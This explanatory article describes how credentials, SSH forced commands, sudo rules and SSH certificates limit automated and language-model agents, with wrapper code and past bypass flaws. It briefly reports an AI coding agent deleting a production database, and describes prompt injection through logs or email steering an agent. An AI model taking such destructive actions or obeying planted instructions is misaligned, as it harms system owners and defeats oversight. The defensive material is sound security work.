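# How access credentials limit what automated agents can do on servers and clusters

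## What a credential decides, and where the decision is enforced

An access credential is a piece of data, such as a key, a certificate or a token, that lets its holder prove an identity or a permission to a computer system. People use credentials to log in, and so do automated agents, which are programs that act on a system without a person approving each step, such as backup scripts, build jobs, monitoring programs and, more recently, software driven by language models. An agent usually runs unattended, so its credential has to be stored where the agent can always reach it. Anyone who takes over the agent can usually reach the credential too.

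A backup machine might run a job at two every morning that connects to a database server and retrieves a copy of the database. The job most likely connects by SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to run commands on a distant machine over an encrypted connection. An SSH client program on the backup machine starts the connection, and an SSH server program on the database server accepts it. The job has a key pair, with the private key stored in a file on the backup machine. An administrator has added the matching public key to a list on the database server of keys that may log in to a particular account. When the job connects, the client uses the private key to sign some data unique to that connection, and the server program checks the signature against the public key. In the session that follows, the client can run commands with that account's permissions.

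What someone who controlled a job could do with its key depends on the permissions of the account the key opens. The script is a poor guide, even if it has ten lines and does one thing, because the server receives only the key and the commands that follow. If the account belongs to an administrator, whoever holds the key can read every file, delete the database, and add a second public key to the list of accepted keys so that they keep access after the first is removed. If the account can only read the database, they can still copy all of it, because copying the database is the job's purpose. No restriction that still lets a job do its work can prevent someone else from misusing that same access.

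### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that identity (the name to which the system attaches permissions) may do what was requested. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how language-model agents get permission to use tools, separates the two because they fail differently. A service can identify exactly which agent sent a request and still have no grounds for granting it.

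Error codes can distinguish an invalid credential from a valid one that doesn't permit the request. OAuth is a widely used scheme for giving programs limited access to web services, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how a program presents its token. A service should answer an expired, revoked or malformed token with status 401. If the token is valid but its scope, the set of actions and resources it permits, doesn't cover the request, the service should answer with status 403 and the label "insufficient_scope".

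A credential limits nothing until some program makes both checks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard who demands a match between something the guard knows and something the visitor possesses. The guard is now called the enforcement point, the program that checks a request against the permissions and can refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. For example, an SSH server checks the key only once, when the session opens. After that, the operating system checks each file access against the account, so an administrator who removes the key does not end a session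 that is already open.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, enforces permissions mainly at a central API server. A cluster is a group of machines managed together, and each machine is a node. Programs run in pods, each made up of one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need) that Kubernetes places together on a node. To change something in the cluster, people and agents send a request to the API server, which authenticates the sender and checks the sender's permissions before acting. On every node, a program called the kubelet gets the list of pods assigned to that node from the API server, starts them and reports on their health. If the nightly job ran as a pod, the API server would check anything it tried to do to the cluster, and the database's own login would limit what it could do to the data. Restricting the job's access at one would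 not restrict its access at the other.

### Permissions on a list, permissions in the token

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished two ways for the guard to get permissions. In a list-oriented system, the guard holds a list of authorized identities. In a ticket-oriented system, the visitor carries the permission and the guard only checks that it is genuine, the way a lock accepts a key.

The choice between lists and tickets matters most when someone wants to revoke access. With a list, an administrator deletes a user's name and that user's next request fails. Tickets are harder to revoke. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, Doe gives Smith a ticket to read some data and later realizes that the data is confidential. Smith has stored a copy of the ticket in some unknown place, so Doe can't disable it. Without extra machinery, Doe can only destroy the data, which also harms everyone else who uses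 it. Smith may also have given copies to other people, and because the guard doesn't check how a visitor got a ticket, it is harder to trace an action to an accountable person. One remedy, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to Redell, is to make each ticket point to an intermediate object that the owner can destroy, though the system must then maintain and look up that object.

Tickets are still used because they are quick to check: the guard makes a comparison instead of searching a list. Most real systems of the 1970s combined lists and tickets, with a list-based guard at the front that handed out temporary tickets for the guards further in. This design is still common. An issuing service checks its list and gives the program a token that lasts, say, an hour, and the short life partly makes up for the difficulty of revoking the token.

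Many such tokens follow the format that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined. A token of this kind holds a set of named statements, or claims, normally with a signature or a similar code that exposes any tampering. Four claims do most of the work:

- the issuer, which is the service that made the token;
- the subject, which is the identity the token is about;
- the audience, which is the service or services meant to accept it;
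- the expiry, after which no service may accept it, give or take a few minutes for clocks that disagree.

For the nightly job, the issuer might be the company's identity service, the subject "backup-job", the audience the database server, and the expiry half past two. The audience claim guards against what Jones and Hardt call token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token made for one server and presents it to another. A service must reject any token that does not list it in the audience claim.

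But all four claims are optional, and under the standard, recipients must ignore any claim they do not understand unless an application specifies otherwise. If an administrator invents a claim that restricts the job to two tables, the signature will keep anyone from altering that claim undetected, but a database whose software has no rule for it will still let the job read everything.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound credentials

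By Jones and Hardt's definition, anyone who has a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a key. Bearer tokens are easy to leak. For instance, Jones and Hardt advise against putting one in a web address because servers are very likely to log the address.

A key-bound credential works only with proof that the holder has a matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to do this for OAuth. When the client first asks for a token, it shows that it holds a private key, and the issuer ties the token to the corresponding public key. The client then attaches a fresh signed proof to every request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The service checks the signature, compares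 the details with the request, and confirms that the issuer tied the token to that key. A thief who finds the token in a log, or runs a malicious service that received it, cannot use it without the private key.

This protection does not stop code that runs inside the client, because that code can have the client sign proofs for it. This limit directly affects the nightly job. Fett and colleagues discuss the case of hostile code in a web page, judge that there is most likely no feasible defence at that level, and leave it out of scope. Such code can even prepare proofs with future timestamps and take them away to use later, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service chooses.

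SSH logins were key-bound long before OAuth existed, since the private key never crosses the network. But the nightly job keeps its private key in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the whole credential. If the key were stored in hardware that prevents export, an intruder would have to stay on the backup machine to use it. The intruder could still run any command the key permits, so limiting the damage would also require narrower permissions.

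### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit damage from accident or error, and theft was barely a consideration. They also pointed out that if few programs have a privilege, there are fewer to investigate when someone misuses it. They saw a use for giving one person several identities, so that someone with access to valuable data could do unrelated work under an identity without that access. By the same reasoning, a nightly job should have its own account rather than use the administrator's.

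Their related principle of fail-safe defaults is to list what a job may do rather than what it may not. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something the job needs, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets the job do something it shouldn't, which can go unnoticed for years.

Least privilege does not prevent every failure, because a program can misuse authority it needs. The standard account, Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics about its use there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output,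 and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found that none worked. The compiler couldn't refuse every name in SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only the billing file wasn't enough, because SYSX had other sensitive files and would acquire more. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

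Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a ticket that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and users can't give a capability they don't have. Hardy wasn't neutral, since his employer, Key Logic, built an operating system on this principle, and the problems with revoking tickets apply to capabilities too. His account of the problem is sound whether or not capabilities are the right solution. The nightly job would be a confused deputy if it read the names of the databases to copy, and where to send them, from a settings file that any developer could edit. A developer with no access to payroll could add payroll to the file, and the job would deliver it without anyone stealing a credential or any check failing.

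### When a language model chooses the actions

An administrator can read a fixed script and work out which permissions it will use. Any other permissions it was granted go unused unless the script has a bug or someone takes it over. When a language model chooses the actions, there is no such script to read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, gives as its first difficulty that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants it authority. In the survey's example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another organization. Permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and a finished report does not prove that the assistant stayed within its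 authority.

The grant therefore has to be judged by everything it permits, in any order, including actions nobody had in mind, and not just by the expected task. Zhou and Zhang recommend the same for testing, where they want evaluators to examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did. A grant can also permit more than it appears to. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X in any way. Checking O'Hara's own permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the permissions on X, or change who may change them, and so on.

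All of a credential's permissions have always mattered in a theft, because a thief can use the ones that the script never uses. An AI model given the same credential can also use those extra permissions, without any theft, as in 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted a production database.

An agent is also a good candidate for a confused deputy. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a confused-deputy problem because the model follows untrusted text using the user's authority. Their example is an inbox, which an agent needs permission to read but which can also deliver an attacker's messages. Tymshare could at least give its compiler a way to choose between two authorities, but a language model receives instructions and outside material as one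 run of text, with no reliable mark of which parts have authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a program outside the model to check each tool call, instead of giving the agent broad trust at the start.

### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow use quite different mechanisms, so we ask the same questions about each. We list the questions below and answer them for the simplest version of the nightly job, which uses an ordinary SSH key with no restrictions.

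1. Who enforces the limit? The SSH server decides whether the key may log in. After that, everything depends on the operating system and on the permissions of the account.
2. How fine is the limit? As fine as the account, which may be far broader than "copy this database".
3. What does a thief gain? Everything that the account can do, from any machine that can reach the server, at any time of day.
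4. How does access end? The key carries no expiry date. An administrator has to delete the public key from every server that lists it, and also close any session that is already open.
5. What is logged? By default OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, records the account, the address of the caller and a fingerprint of the key at login, but not the commands that follow. An intruder with an administrator's account can alter even that record if the only copy is on the same server.

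## An SSH key that can run only one command

An administrator can restrict the nightly job's key without changing the key or the job, by adding a few words before the public key on the database server. These words specify a forced command, which the administrator chooses and the SSH server runs in place of whatever a client using that key requests.

### The key line and the login

The list of accepted public keys is a text file called authorized_keys. The SSH server program, sshd, looks for it by default in the .ssh directory inside the account's home directory. The manual page for OpenBSD's *sshd* gives the format (the OpenBSD project develops OpenSSH). Each line holds one key in up to four fields: options, the type of key, the key itself, and a comment that has no effect. A line without options gives the unrestricted key of the previous section. A restricted line for the nightly job could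 look like this, with the key shortened:

```
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/dump-db" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3... nightly-backup
```

Four options matter most for unattended keys:

- `command="..."` sets the forced command.
- `restrict` turns off the extras that a client can request. These are forwarding (explained below), a pseudo-terminal (a software stand-in for a screen and keyboard, which interactive programs need) and a personal start-up script, `~/.ssh/rc`. It is also meant to cover any restriction that later versions introduce. An administrator who needs one extra back can name it, as in `restrict,pty`.
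- `from="..."` accepts the key only from listed addresses.
- `expiry-time="..."` gives the key an end date.

Suppose a thief has copied the job's private key and asks the server to open an interactive shell or run a command that deletes the database. OpenBSD's *session.c*, the source file that handles SSH sessions, contains the later steps of the login.

1. The client proves that it holds the private key. sshd finds the matching public key and reads the options on its line.
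2. The client makes its request. sshd sets the request aside and substitutes `/usr/local/bin/dump-db`. It does the same if the client asks for a subsystem, a named service such as file transfer.
3. sshd starts a new process and switches it to the account's user, so the operating system applies that account's permissions from here on.
4. sshd prepares the environment, a set of named text values that every program inherits from the one that started it. If the client asked for a command, sshd copies the text of that command into a variable called `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`.
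5. sshd starts the account's login shell, the program that normally interprets what a user types, and passes it the forced command to run.

The thief gets only a copy of the database. `dump-db` ignores `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, so the request to delete has no effect. A shell still runs in step 5, although the client cannot type into it, and this caused a serious security problem in 2014.

An administrator can also force a command in sshd_config, the server's main configuration file, with a setting called ForceCommand. If both the configuration and the key line force a command, the configuration wins. One of the project's automated tests, OpenBSD's *forcecommand.sh* (2023), checks this with a key line that forces a command that always fails and a configuration that forces one that always succeeds. The login has to succeed. (A certificate can carry a forced command too, and if the key line also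 has one, sshd accepts the certificate only when the two are identical.)

Because ForceCommand overrides `command=`, it can undo a key's restriction by accident. A company might use ForceCommand to send every login through a script that records the session and then runs whatever the client asked for. That script would replace `dump-db`, and the restricted key could then run anything. Unlike ForceCommand, `command=` applies only to logins with that one key. If the account also has a password or a second, unrestricted key, anyone with either can bypass the restriction.

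### Three commands for a language-model agent

The nightly job needs one fixed command, but a language-model agent usually needs a few. Consider an agent that runs in a container on a server and looks after a web application that runs on the server itself, outside the container. It may do three things on its host: check whether the application is running, read the last 200 lines of its log, and restart it. The administrator creates an account called agentops with no password, puts a private key in the container, and writes one key line on the host:

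```
restrict,from="172.18.0.5",command="/usr/local/sbin/agent-gate" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3... web-agent
```

The address is the container's. The forced command, agent-gate, is a wrapper, a small program that reads the client's request and decides whether to carry it out:

```python
#!/usr/bin/python3 -I
import os, sys, syslog

ALLOWED = {
    ("status", "web"):  ["/usr/bin/systemctl", "--no-pager", "status", "web.service"],
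    ("logs", "web"):    ["/usr/bin/tail", "-n", "200", "/var/log/web/app.log"],
    ("restart", "web"): ["/usr/bin/sudo", "-n", "/usr/bin/systemctl", "restart", "web.service"],
}

words = tuple(os.environ.get("SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND", "").split())
syslog.syslog("agent-gate: " + repr(words))
if words not in ALLOWED:
    sys.exit("refused")
command = ALLOWED[words]
os.execve(command[0], command, {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin"})
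```

To read the log, the agent connects and asks for `logs web`. The wrapper splits the text at the spaces, writes the words to the system log, and looks for exactly that sequence of words in its table. If there is no match, the wrapper refuses the request. If there is a match, it takes the program and all its arguments from the table, so none of the client's text reaches the program. It then starts the program directly, without a shell. The `-I` in the top line stops Python from loading extra code from the account's home directory.

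A faulty wrapper can look simpler. This one assumes that the administrator has put three scripts called status, logs and restart in one directory:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
case "$SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND" in
    status*|logs*|restart*) sh -c "/usr/local/lib/agent/$SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND" ;;
    *) echo "refused" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
```

The check covers only the start of the request, because each asterisk accepts any text after the permitted word. The wrapper then passes the whole request to a new shell. Certain punctuation marks separate commands in a shell, so a client can add another command after a permitted one and the shell will run both. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, because every legitimate request works as it does with the good wrapper. Searching the text for dangerous characters is a weak fix because it relies on a list of what to forbid. The shell programmer lhunath, in *ssh original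 command*, advises against ever treating this variable as shell code.

Administrators can use a ready-made wrapper such as authprogs' *SSH Command Authenticator*, which compares each request with a configuration file and can also check which key the client used and where it connected from. *Scoped privileged-command key (SSH forced-command allowlist)*, a guide for people who run agents, uses the same pattern for an agent that may clone, reconfigure and start one particular virtual machine. Each of that agent's requests must pass both an approval step, which determines whether the action should happen, and the wrapper, which limits what the connection can do at all.

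Even with the good wrapper, someone can mislead the agent through the application's log. The log probably contains text from strangers, such as the addresses they requested, so it can carry a prompt injection. Through this key, an injected instruction can only cause needless restarts, but it could cause one every few seconds because the wrapper doesn't limit how often the agent can request them. The risk grows if the agent also edits the application's code, because a restart then runs the agent's code on the host with the application's permissions.

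Some forced commands still let the agent run any shell command. In one example for Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project for running agents in isolated containers, every SSH session goes through a program called agent-box, which gives the agent tools for working with files and processes and for running shell commands. The container is what limits the agent's access, and the example keeps cluster credentials out of it. The forced command makes the agent use a uniform set of tools, but someone who stole the key could still run any command inside that container.

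### A sudo rule for the privileged step

Checking the application and reading its log need no special rights if agentops may read the log file. Restarting a system service does. The wrapper uses sudo, a program that lets an account run chosen commands as another user, usually root, the administrator account with power over the whole machine. sudo normally asks for the caller's own password, according to the copy of its manual that Debian publishes, unless the administrator has turned this off for the user or command. An unattended agent can't type a password, so the rule has to turn it off:

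```
agentops ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart web.service
```

This lets agentops run systemctl, the standard Linux tool for controlling services, as root without a password, but only with exactly these two arguments. If the rule stopped after `/usr/bin/systemctl`, the account could use every function of systemctl as root, which is enough to take over the machine. Woodward tested several forms of rule in *fuzzy command acceptance?* and found that a rule listing no arguments accepted any, while one with a fixed argument rejected extras. To permit a program only without arguments, an administrator has to write an empty pair of quotation marks after it.

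Replacing `web.service` with an asterisk makes the rule cover services added later, but it also allows arguments the administrator may not have intended. An asterisk in a program's path doesn't match slashes, so it can't reach into other directories, but in the arguments it does, as the manual text quoted in Compass Security's *dangerous sudoers entries part 4 wildcards* (2012) explains. It also matches spaces, and Todd Miller (2012), sudo's maintainer, added a note to the manual that a wildcard can match several words. So a rule meant to let an agent read any one file in `/var/log/web/` as root would also let it name a second file anywhere on the system. An asterisk can also match nothing, so a rule ending in one can accept a command with no arguments. Miller (2023) explained to an administrator who was surprised by this that sudo matches the command and its arguments as separate strings.

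A post by the Sudo project (2022) shows how this can defeat an explicit prohibition. Its example rule lets a helper change anyone's password except root's. The exception covers only the exact command, so the helper could get past it by adding an option after root's name. The fix is a regular expression that allows a single word and nothing after it. Sudo has accepted these more precise patterns since version 1.9.10, but the post describes them as easy to get wrong and hard to read the next day. The web agent needs no patterns. If it later looks after four services, four complete rules will be longer than one with an asterisk, but anyone can check them by reading them.

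The sudo rule is also a second check. If someone bypassed agent-gate and could run any command as agentops, sudo would still refuse every root command except this restart. This protection depends on who can change the file that defines web.service, because that file determines what systemctl starts. If agentops could write to it, it could use the restart to run anything as root.

### What the command option leaves open

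Besides running commands, an SSH client can request port forwarding, in which sshd opens a network connection from the server to another address and relays traffic between that address and the client. If the web agent's key line had the `command` option but not `restrict`, the agent still couldn't run a fourth command, but it could connect through the host to a database that accepts only local connections. The traffic would reach the database as if it came from the host itself.

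Agent forwarding is named after ssh-agent, a program that holds a user's private keys and signs with them on request (unrelated to automated agents). Forwarding lets programs on the server request signatures made with keys that stay on the client's machine. The main danger is to the client, because anyone who controls the server account can use those keys to log in elsewhere while the connection lasts.

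A client can avoid the forced command by logging in and never asking for a command or a shell. sshd then has no request to replace, so the forced command never starts, but forwarding is still available. When a user complained that this made the word "force" meaningless, Damien Miller (2011), one of OpenSSH's main developers, replied that sshd can't refuse such clients because it has no good way to distinguish a client that will never ask for a command from one that is slow to ask.

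According to OpenSSH's *sshd_config* manual, disabling port forwarding does not improve security for users who have a shell, since they can install their own forwarding program. A forced command takes the shell away, so disabling port forwarding does improve security for these keys.

OpenSSH has two switches meant to close all of these gaps at once. One is `restrict` on the key line. Damien Miller (2016) added the other, DisableForwarding, to sshd_config, and intended it to cover every kind of forwarding, including any that the developers might add later. Both switches turned out to have holes, and the developers found related problems nearby:

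- In version 10.0, from April 2025, the developers fixed DisableForwarding, which had failed to turn off agent forwarding and X11 forwarding (a way to show a server's windows on the client's screen). The notes for OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) point out that servers have X11 forwarding off by default and clients have agent forwarding off by default. Tenable's *CVE 2025 32728* page lists the fault under that number in the public catalogue of security flaws.
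- In version 10.3, from April 2026, OpenSSH (2026) added a warning to the manual that ForceCommand does not turn off forwarding. The software behaved as before. The developers had evidently concluded that administrators were assuming otherwise.
- In version 10.4, from July 2026, OpenSSH (2026) fixed a fault in internal-sftp, a file-transfer server built into sshd that administrators often use as a forced command. sshd had silently dropped everything after the ninth argument. If the tenth was the option that makes the server read-only, the client could write files. The same version fixed DisableForwarding again, because it had not overridden a setting that permits tunnels, which join the client and server at the network level as a VPN does.
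- In version 10.5, from August 2026, OpenSSH (2026) made `restrict` apply to tunnels as well. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the catalogue number for this fault, CVE-2026-73283.

Few servers were exposed to the tunnel faults, because sshd does not permit tunnels unless an administrator turns them on. On servers where someone had turned them on for another purpose, a key meant for a single command could have connected its holder to the server's network. An administrator who had followed the manual exactly would have had no reason to suspect this. Using both switches helps, as does leaving tunnels off. Fixes can also take a while to arrive through a Linux distribution. In July 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-59999* page for the DisableForwarding tunnel fault still listed packages in three Debian releases as vulnerable. More such faults are likely to surface, since the OpenSSH team says it has received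 many security reports found by AI models or with their help, and has begun to publish releases more often as a result.

### One Git account for many users

Git is the most widely used system for storing and sharing versions of source code, and Git servers use forced commands on a large scale. Everyone who connects to such a server by SSH typically logs in to the same account, often called git. The operating system can't tell the users apart, so the server has to work out who is connecting from the key. It does this with one line for each key, and each line passes a different name to the same program:

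```
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/repo-gate alice" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3... 
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/repo-gate build-7" ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3... 
```

When Alice sends changes to the payroll repository, her Git client logs in as git and requests `git-receive-pack` with the repository's name. sshd recognizes her key and runs `repo-gate alice`. `repo-gate` reads the requested operation and the repository's name from `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, checks its own list to see whether alice may write to payroll, and only then starts `git-receive-pack`. The build job build-7 might have permission to read that repository and no other. The hosting program Gitolite works this way.

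The client chooses the operation and the repository but can't change the user's name, which comes from a file on the server. The build job therefore can't claim to be Alice without her private key. The site must never register one public key for two users, because sshd would then treat both as the same person. Every process runs as the git account, so only repo-gate prevents one customer from reaching another's code, and a mistake in it can expose every repository on the server.

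A site with many keys can use the AuthorizedKeysCommand setting to have sshd run a program to get the matching line instead of searching a file. OpenBSD's *sshd_config* manual recommends running the program under an account that does nothing else. sshd can pass the program details of the login, such as the user name, as arguments. Since version 10.3, the manual has warned that sshd inserts these details without filtering them, so the program has to handle them as carefully as agent-gate handles a request.

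### A help page that could run commands

Git includes a program called git-shell that restricts what SSH users can run. It accepts three built-in commands, for receiving changes, sending changes and sending an archive, plus any that the administrator adds. It avoids the mistake in the faulty wrapper above because it splits the request into words itself and starts the command without a shell. In April 2017, however, a security researcher found a way around these restrictions (CVE-2017-8386) and described it on the security blog Insinuator.

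Two of the three permitted commands accepted a help option, which made Git open the command's manual page. On most systems, manual pages open in a pager, a program that shows long text one screen at a time. The usual pager, less, can also open other files, save the text it shows to a file, and run system commands. git-shell checked that the command was on its list, but did not check what the command might do with an unusual argument.

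How much an attacker gained depended on how the administrator had set up git-shell. The recommended way was to make it the account's login shell. When a user runs a system command from inside the pager less, less passes it to the login shell. With the recommended setup, git-shell received the command and applied its usual restrictions, so an attacker could read files and list directories but not run arbitrary commands. The other way was to keep an ordinary shell such as bash as the login shell and name git-shell in a forced command on the key line. In that setup, less passed the command to bash, which ran it, because a forced command replaces the client's request but doesn't change the login shell.

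The `no-pty` option, which `restrict` includes, blocked the attack in both set-ups. The pager `less` accepts interactive commands only if it has a terminal, and with `no-pty` the server refuses to provide one, so `less` would just print the manual page and stop. The option didn't fix the underlying mistake, but the attack happened to depend on a terminal, which the job never needed. Git's developers released fixed versions on 10 May 2017, fifteen days after the report.

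The web agent's wrapper could have had the same problem, because `systemctl status` also opens a pager when it has a terminal. The table includes `--no-pager` to prevent this. `restrict` on the key line also prevents it by denying the session a terminal, so either precaution would be enough.

### Shellshock

In September 2014, researchers disclosed Shellshock, a flaw in bash, the usual login shell on Linux. On many servers, it let the holder of a restricted key run any command before the forced command started. Programs could pass bash a function, a named piece of shell code, through an environment variable. When bash started, it read every variable whose value looked like a function definition, and because of the flaw, it also ran any text that came after the definition.

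In steps 4 and 5 of the SSH login, sshd put the client's text into `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, as documented, and then started the account's login shell to run the forced command. If that shell was bash, it read the variable first and ran whatever the client had put there. No wrapper could have prevented this, because bash had already run the text by the time the wrapper started. An attacker with a key for fetching one backup could therefore run commands with all the permissions of the backup account.

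Updating bash fixed the flaw, because current versions accept functions only from variables whose names have a special form, which `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` doesn't have. Administrators can also reduce exposure to similar flaws by giving restricted accounts a simpler login shell than bash. If an agent only transfers files, forcing `internal-sftp` avoids the shell entirely. Pogner (2025), in *documentation changes for no-pty and force-command*, found that sshd then doesn't start the login shell, so the account's shell can even be `/bin/false`, which only exits.

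The client may also be able to set other variables, though sshd ignores nearly all of them by default. An administrator can accept more by listing them under the AcceptEnv setting, but OpenSSH's developers warn that some variables can be used to escape a restricted environment. An agent that needs to pass a value to its host can put it in the request, where the wrapper will check it.

### What the restriction guarantees

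If sshd works as documented, a session opened with this key starts only the forced command, under the account's own user. With `restrict`, the key's holder also can't use forwarding. OpenSSH guarantees nothing about what the program does after it starts, so the strength of the limit depends on the program, anything else it can start, and the arguments it accepts. In *Restricted Shells*, Russell Jones (2019) similarly says that the program should accept few inputs or none, and that the administrator should be confident that no input leads to running arbitrary code. Even git is risky as a forced command, Jones notes, because it can run scripts stored with a repository. Jones's employer, Teleport, sells an alternative to OpenSSH, but the git-shell flaw supports the point.

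The limit also depends on what the account can write to. Suppose a backup job's key line forces a file-transfer program. If the job can write anywhere in its home directory, it can upload a new authorized_keys file that removes the restrictions on its own key, and get a full shell at the next login. Some shells also read a start-up file from the home directory before running even a single command, and `restrict` does not prevent that. It is safest to store the key line outside the home directory, in a file that only root can change, and to limit the job to a directory that holds only backups. The sshd_config settings for these are AuthorizedKeysFile and ChrootDirectory.

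A thief who copies the web agent's key can run only the agent's three commands, and only from the container's address. The log may be the most valuable thing the thief can get this way, if it contains users' names or session tokens. With the nightly job's key, a thief can still get the entire database.

To end access, an administrator deletes the key's line or, if it has an expiry time, lets it expire. As with any SSH key, they also have to close open connections. They have to do the same after tightening a line that allowed too much, because sshd reads the options only at login, as O'Reilly's chapter *Public-Key-Based Configuration* explains.

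sshd records the forced command if its logging level is more detailed than the default, but that command is the same for every session with the key. The command the client requested is only in `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, and it is lost when the session ends unless the wrapper saves it. agent-gate writes it to the system log before deciding whether to allow it, so the log includes refused requests. Repeated refusals from a language-model agent are worth investigating, since the agent may need a fourth command, or someone may have planted instructions in something it reads.

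## SSH certificates that expire, and the 2026 flaw in how they were matched

An administrator can end the web agent's access by deleting one line from one file. Doing the same for a deploy job that installs new versions of a company's software on 3,000 servers means editing 3,000 files. Some of those servers will be off that day, and others may later be restored from an old backup that still contains the deleted line. Adding or replacing a key takes another round of edits. An expiry time on each line would end access without an edit, but someone would have to send out new lines before the old ones expired.

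SSH certificates avoid most of this work. A certificate authority (CA) is a service whose signature makes a certificate valid. An administrator puts the CA's public key on every server once. When the deploy job needs to log in, it sends its public key to the CA, which returns a signed certificate. Until the certificate expires, the holder of the matching private key can log in under the names it lists. A server that doesn't have the job's key on file accepts it because it trusts the CA. OpenSSH has supported certificates since 2010.

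### The fields of a certificate

OpenSSH's developers designed their own format, which is much simpler than the X.509 certificates that websites and Kubernetes use. Damien Miller (2026), in *SSH Certificate Format*, proposes it as an internet standard. The main fields are:

- **Public key.** This is the key that the certificate vouches for. The private key stays with its holder, and the CA never sees it.
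- **Serial number.** The CA can number its certificates so that administrators have a short way to refer to each one. A zero means that the CA doesn't number them.
- **Role.** A certificate is for either a user or a host. Host certificates let a server prove its identity to clients, and no server may accept one as a login.
- **Key ID.** The CA fills in this free text, which identifies the holder in logs.
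- **Principals.** These are the names that the holder may log in as.
- **Validity times.** The certificate works from the first time up to, but not including, the second.
- **Critical options.** These restrict the holder. The draft defines three: `force-command` sets a forced command, `source-address` lists the addresses from which the certificate works, and `verify-required` demands that a person confirm each login with a PIN or fingerprint on a hardware key.
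- **Extensions.** These permit extras such as port forwarding, agent forwarding or a pseudo-terminal. If an extension is absent, the server must refuse that extra.
- **CA key and signature.** The signature covers everything before it, so any change to the certificate invalidates it.

There is also a random value, so that nobody can prepare two different certificates in advance to which the same signature would apply.

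A certificate doesn't need to be secret, because the client must also sign data from each connection with the private key. This makes the certificate a key-bound credential, so someone who finds only the certificate in a log can't use it to log in.

An unattended job can't use `verify-required`, because nobody is there to type the PIN. But if an administrator runs a coding agent on the laptop that holds their SSH key, a certificate with `verify-required` keeps the agent from logging in to servers as the administrator without their noticing.

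By default, ssh-keygen, OpenSSH's signing tool, issues certificates that never expire and that include the extensions for forwarding, terminals and start-up scripts. The person running it can set a validity period and remove these extensions.

### Why a server must refuse an unknown restriction

Servers in a large company run different versions of SSH software, so a certificate sometimes contains an item that an older server doesn't recognize. The certificate format requires the server to refuse the whole certificate if the unknown item is a critical option, and to ignore the item if it is an extension.

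Suppose the company invents a critical option that limits a certificate to weekdays. If an older server ignored the option, the job could log in on a Sunday and nobody would know the restriction had failed, so refusing the certificate is safer, though inconvenient. An extension adds a permission, so a server that ignores one gives the job fewer permissions than the CA intended. According to OpenSSH's description of the format, the two fields exist so that a server can't accidentally grant access by ignoring a restriction it doesn't recognize, and developers can still add features without breaking certificates on older servers.

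JSON Web Tokens lack this protection, because services normally ignore claims they don't recognize. But the protection also means that a company can't use a new critical option until every server the job needs runs software that supports it.

### Ten minutes for a deploy job

Suppose the deploy job starts at 14:00 and has to update the company's web servers. It generates a new key pair and gets a certificate from the CA. `ssh-keygen -L` would display the certificate roughly like this, with the fingerprints left out:

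```
Type: ssh-ed25519-cert-v01@openssh.com user certificate
Key ID: "deploy-web run 4812"
Serial: 90417
Valid: from 2026-12-01T14:00:00 to 2026-12-01T14:10:00
Principals:
        deploy
Critical Options:
        force-command /usr/local/bin/deploy-web
        source-address 10.20.0.0/24
Extensions: (none)
```

The address range covers the 256 addresses that start with 10.20.0, which the company uses for its build machines. The forced command, `deploy-web`, installs the newest approved version of the web application and takes no input from the client.

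When the job connects and asks for the account `deploy`, the server program, sshd, makes these checks:

1. It confirms that it accepts this type of key. Since version 10.5, OpenSSH (2026) has done this before decoding the key, so that strangers can reach less of the code. sshd then decodes the certificate, verifies the CA's signature, and checks that it accepts the algorithm the CA signed with, a check that appears in OpenBSD's *auth2-pubkey.c*.
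2. It looks for the certificate and the CA's key on its revocation list, if it has one.
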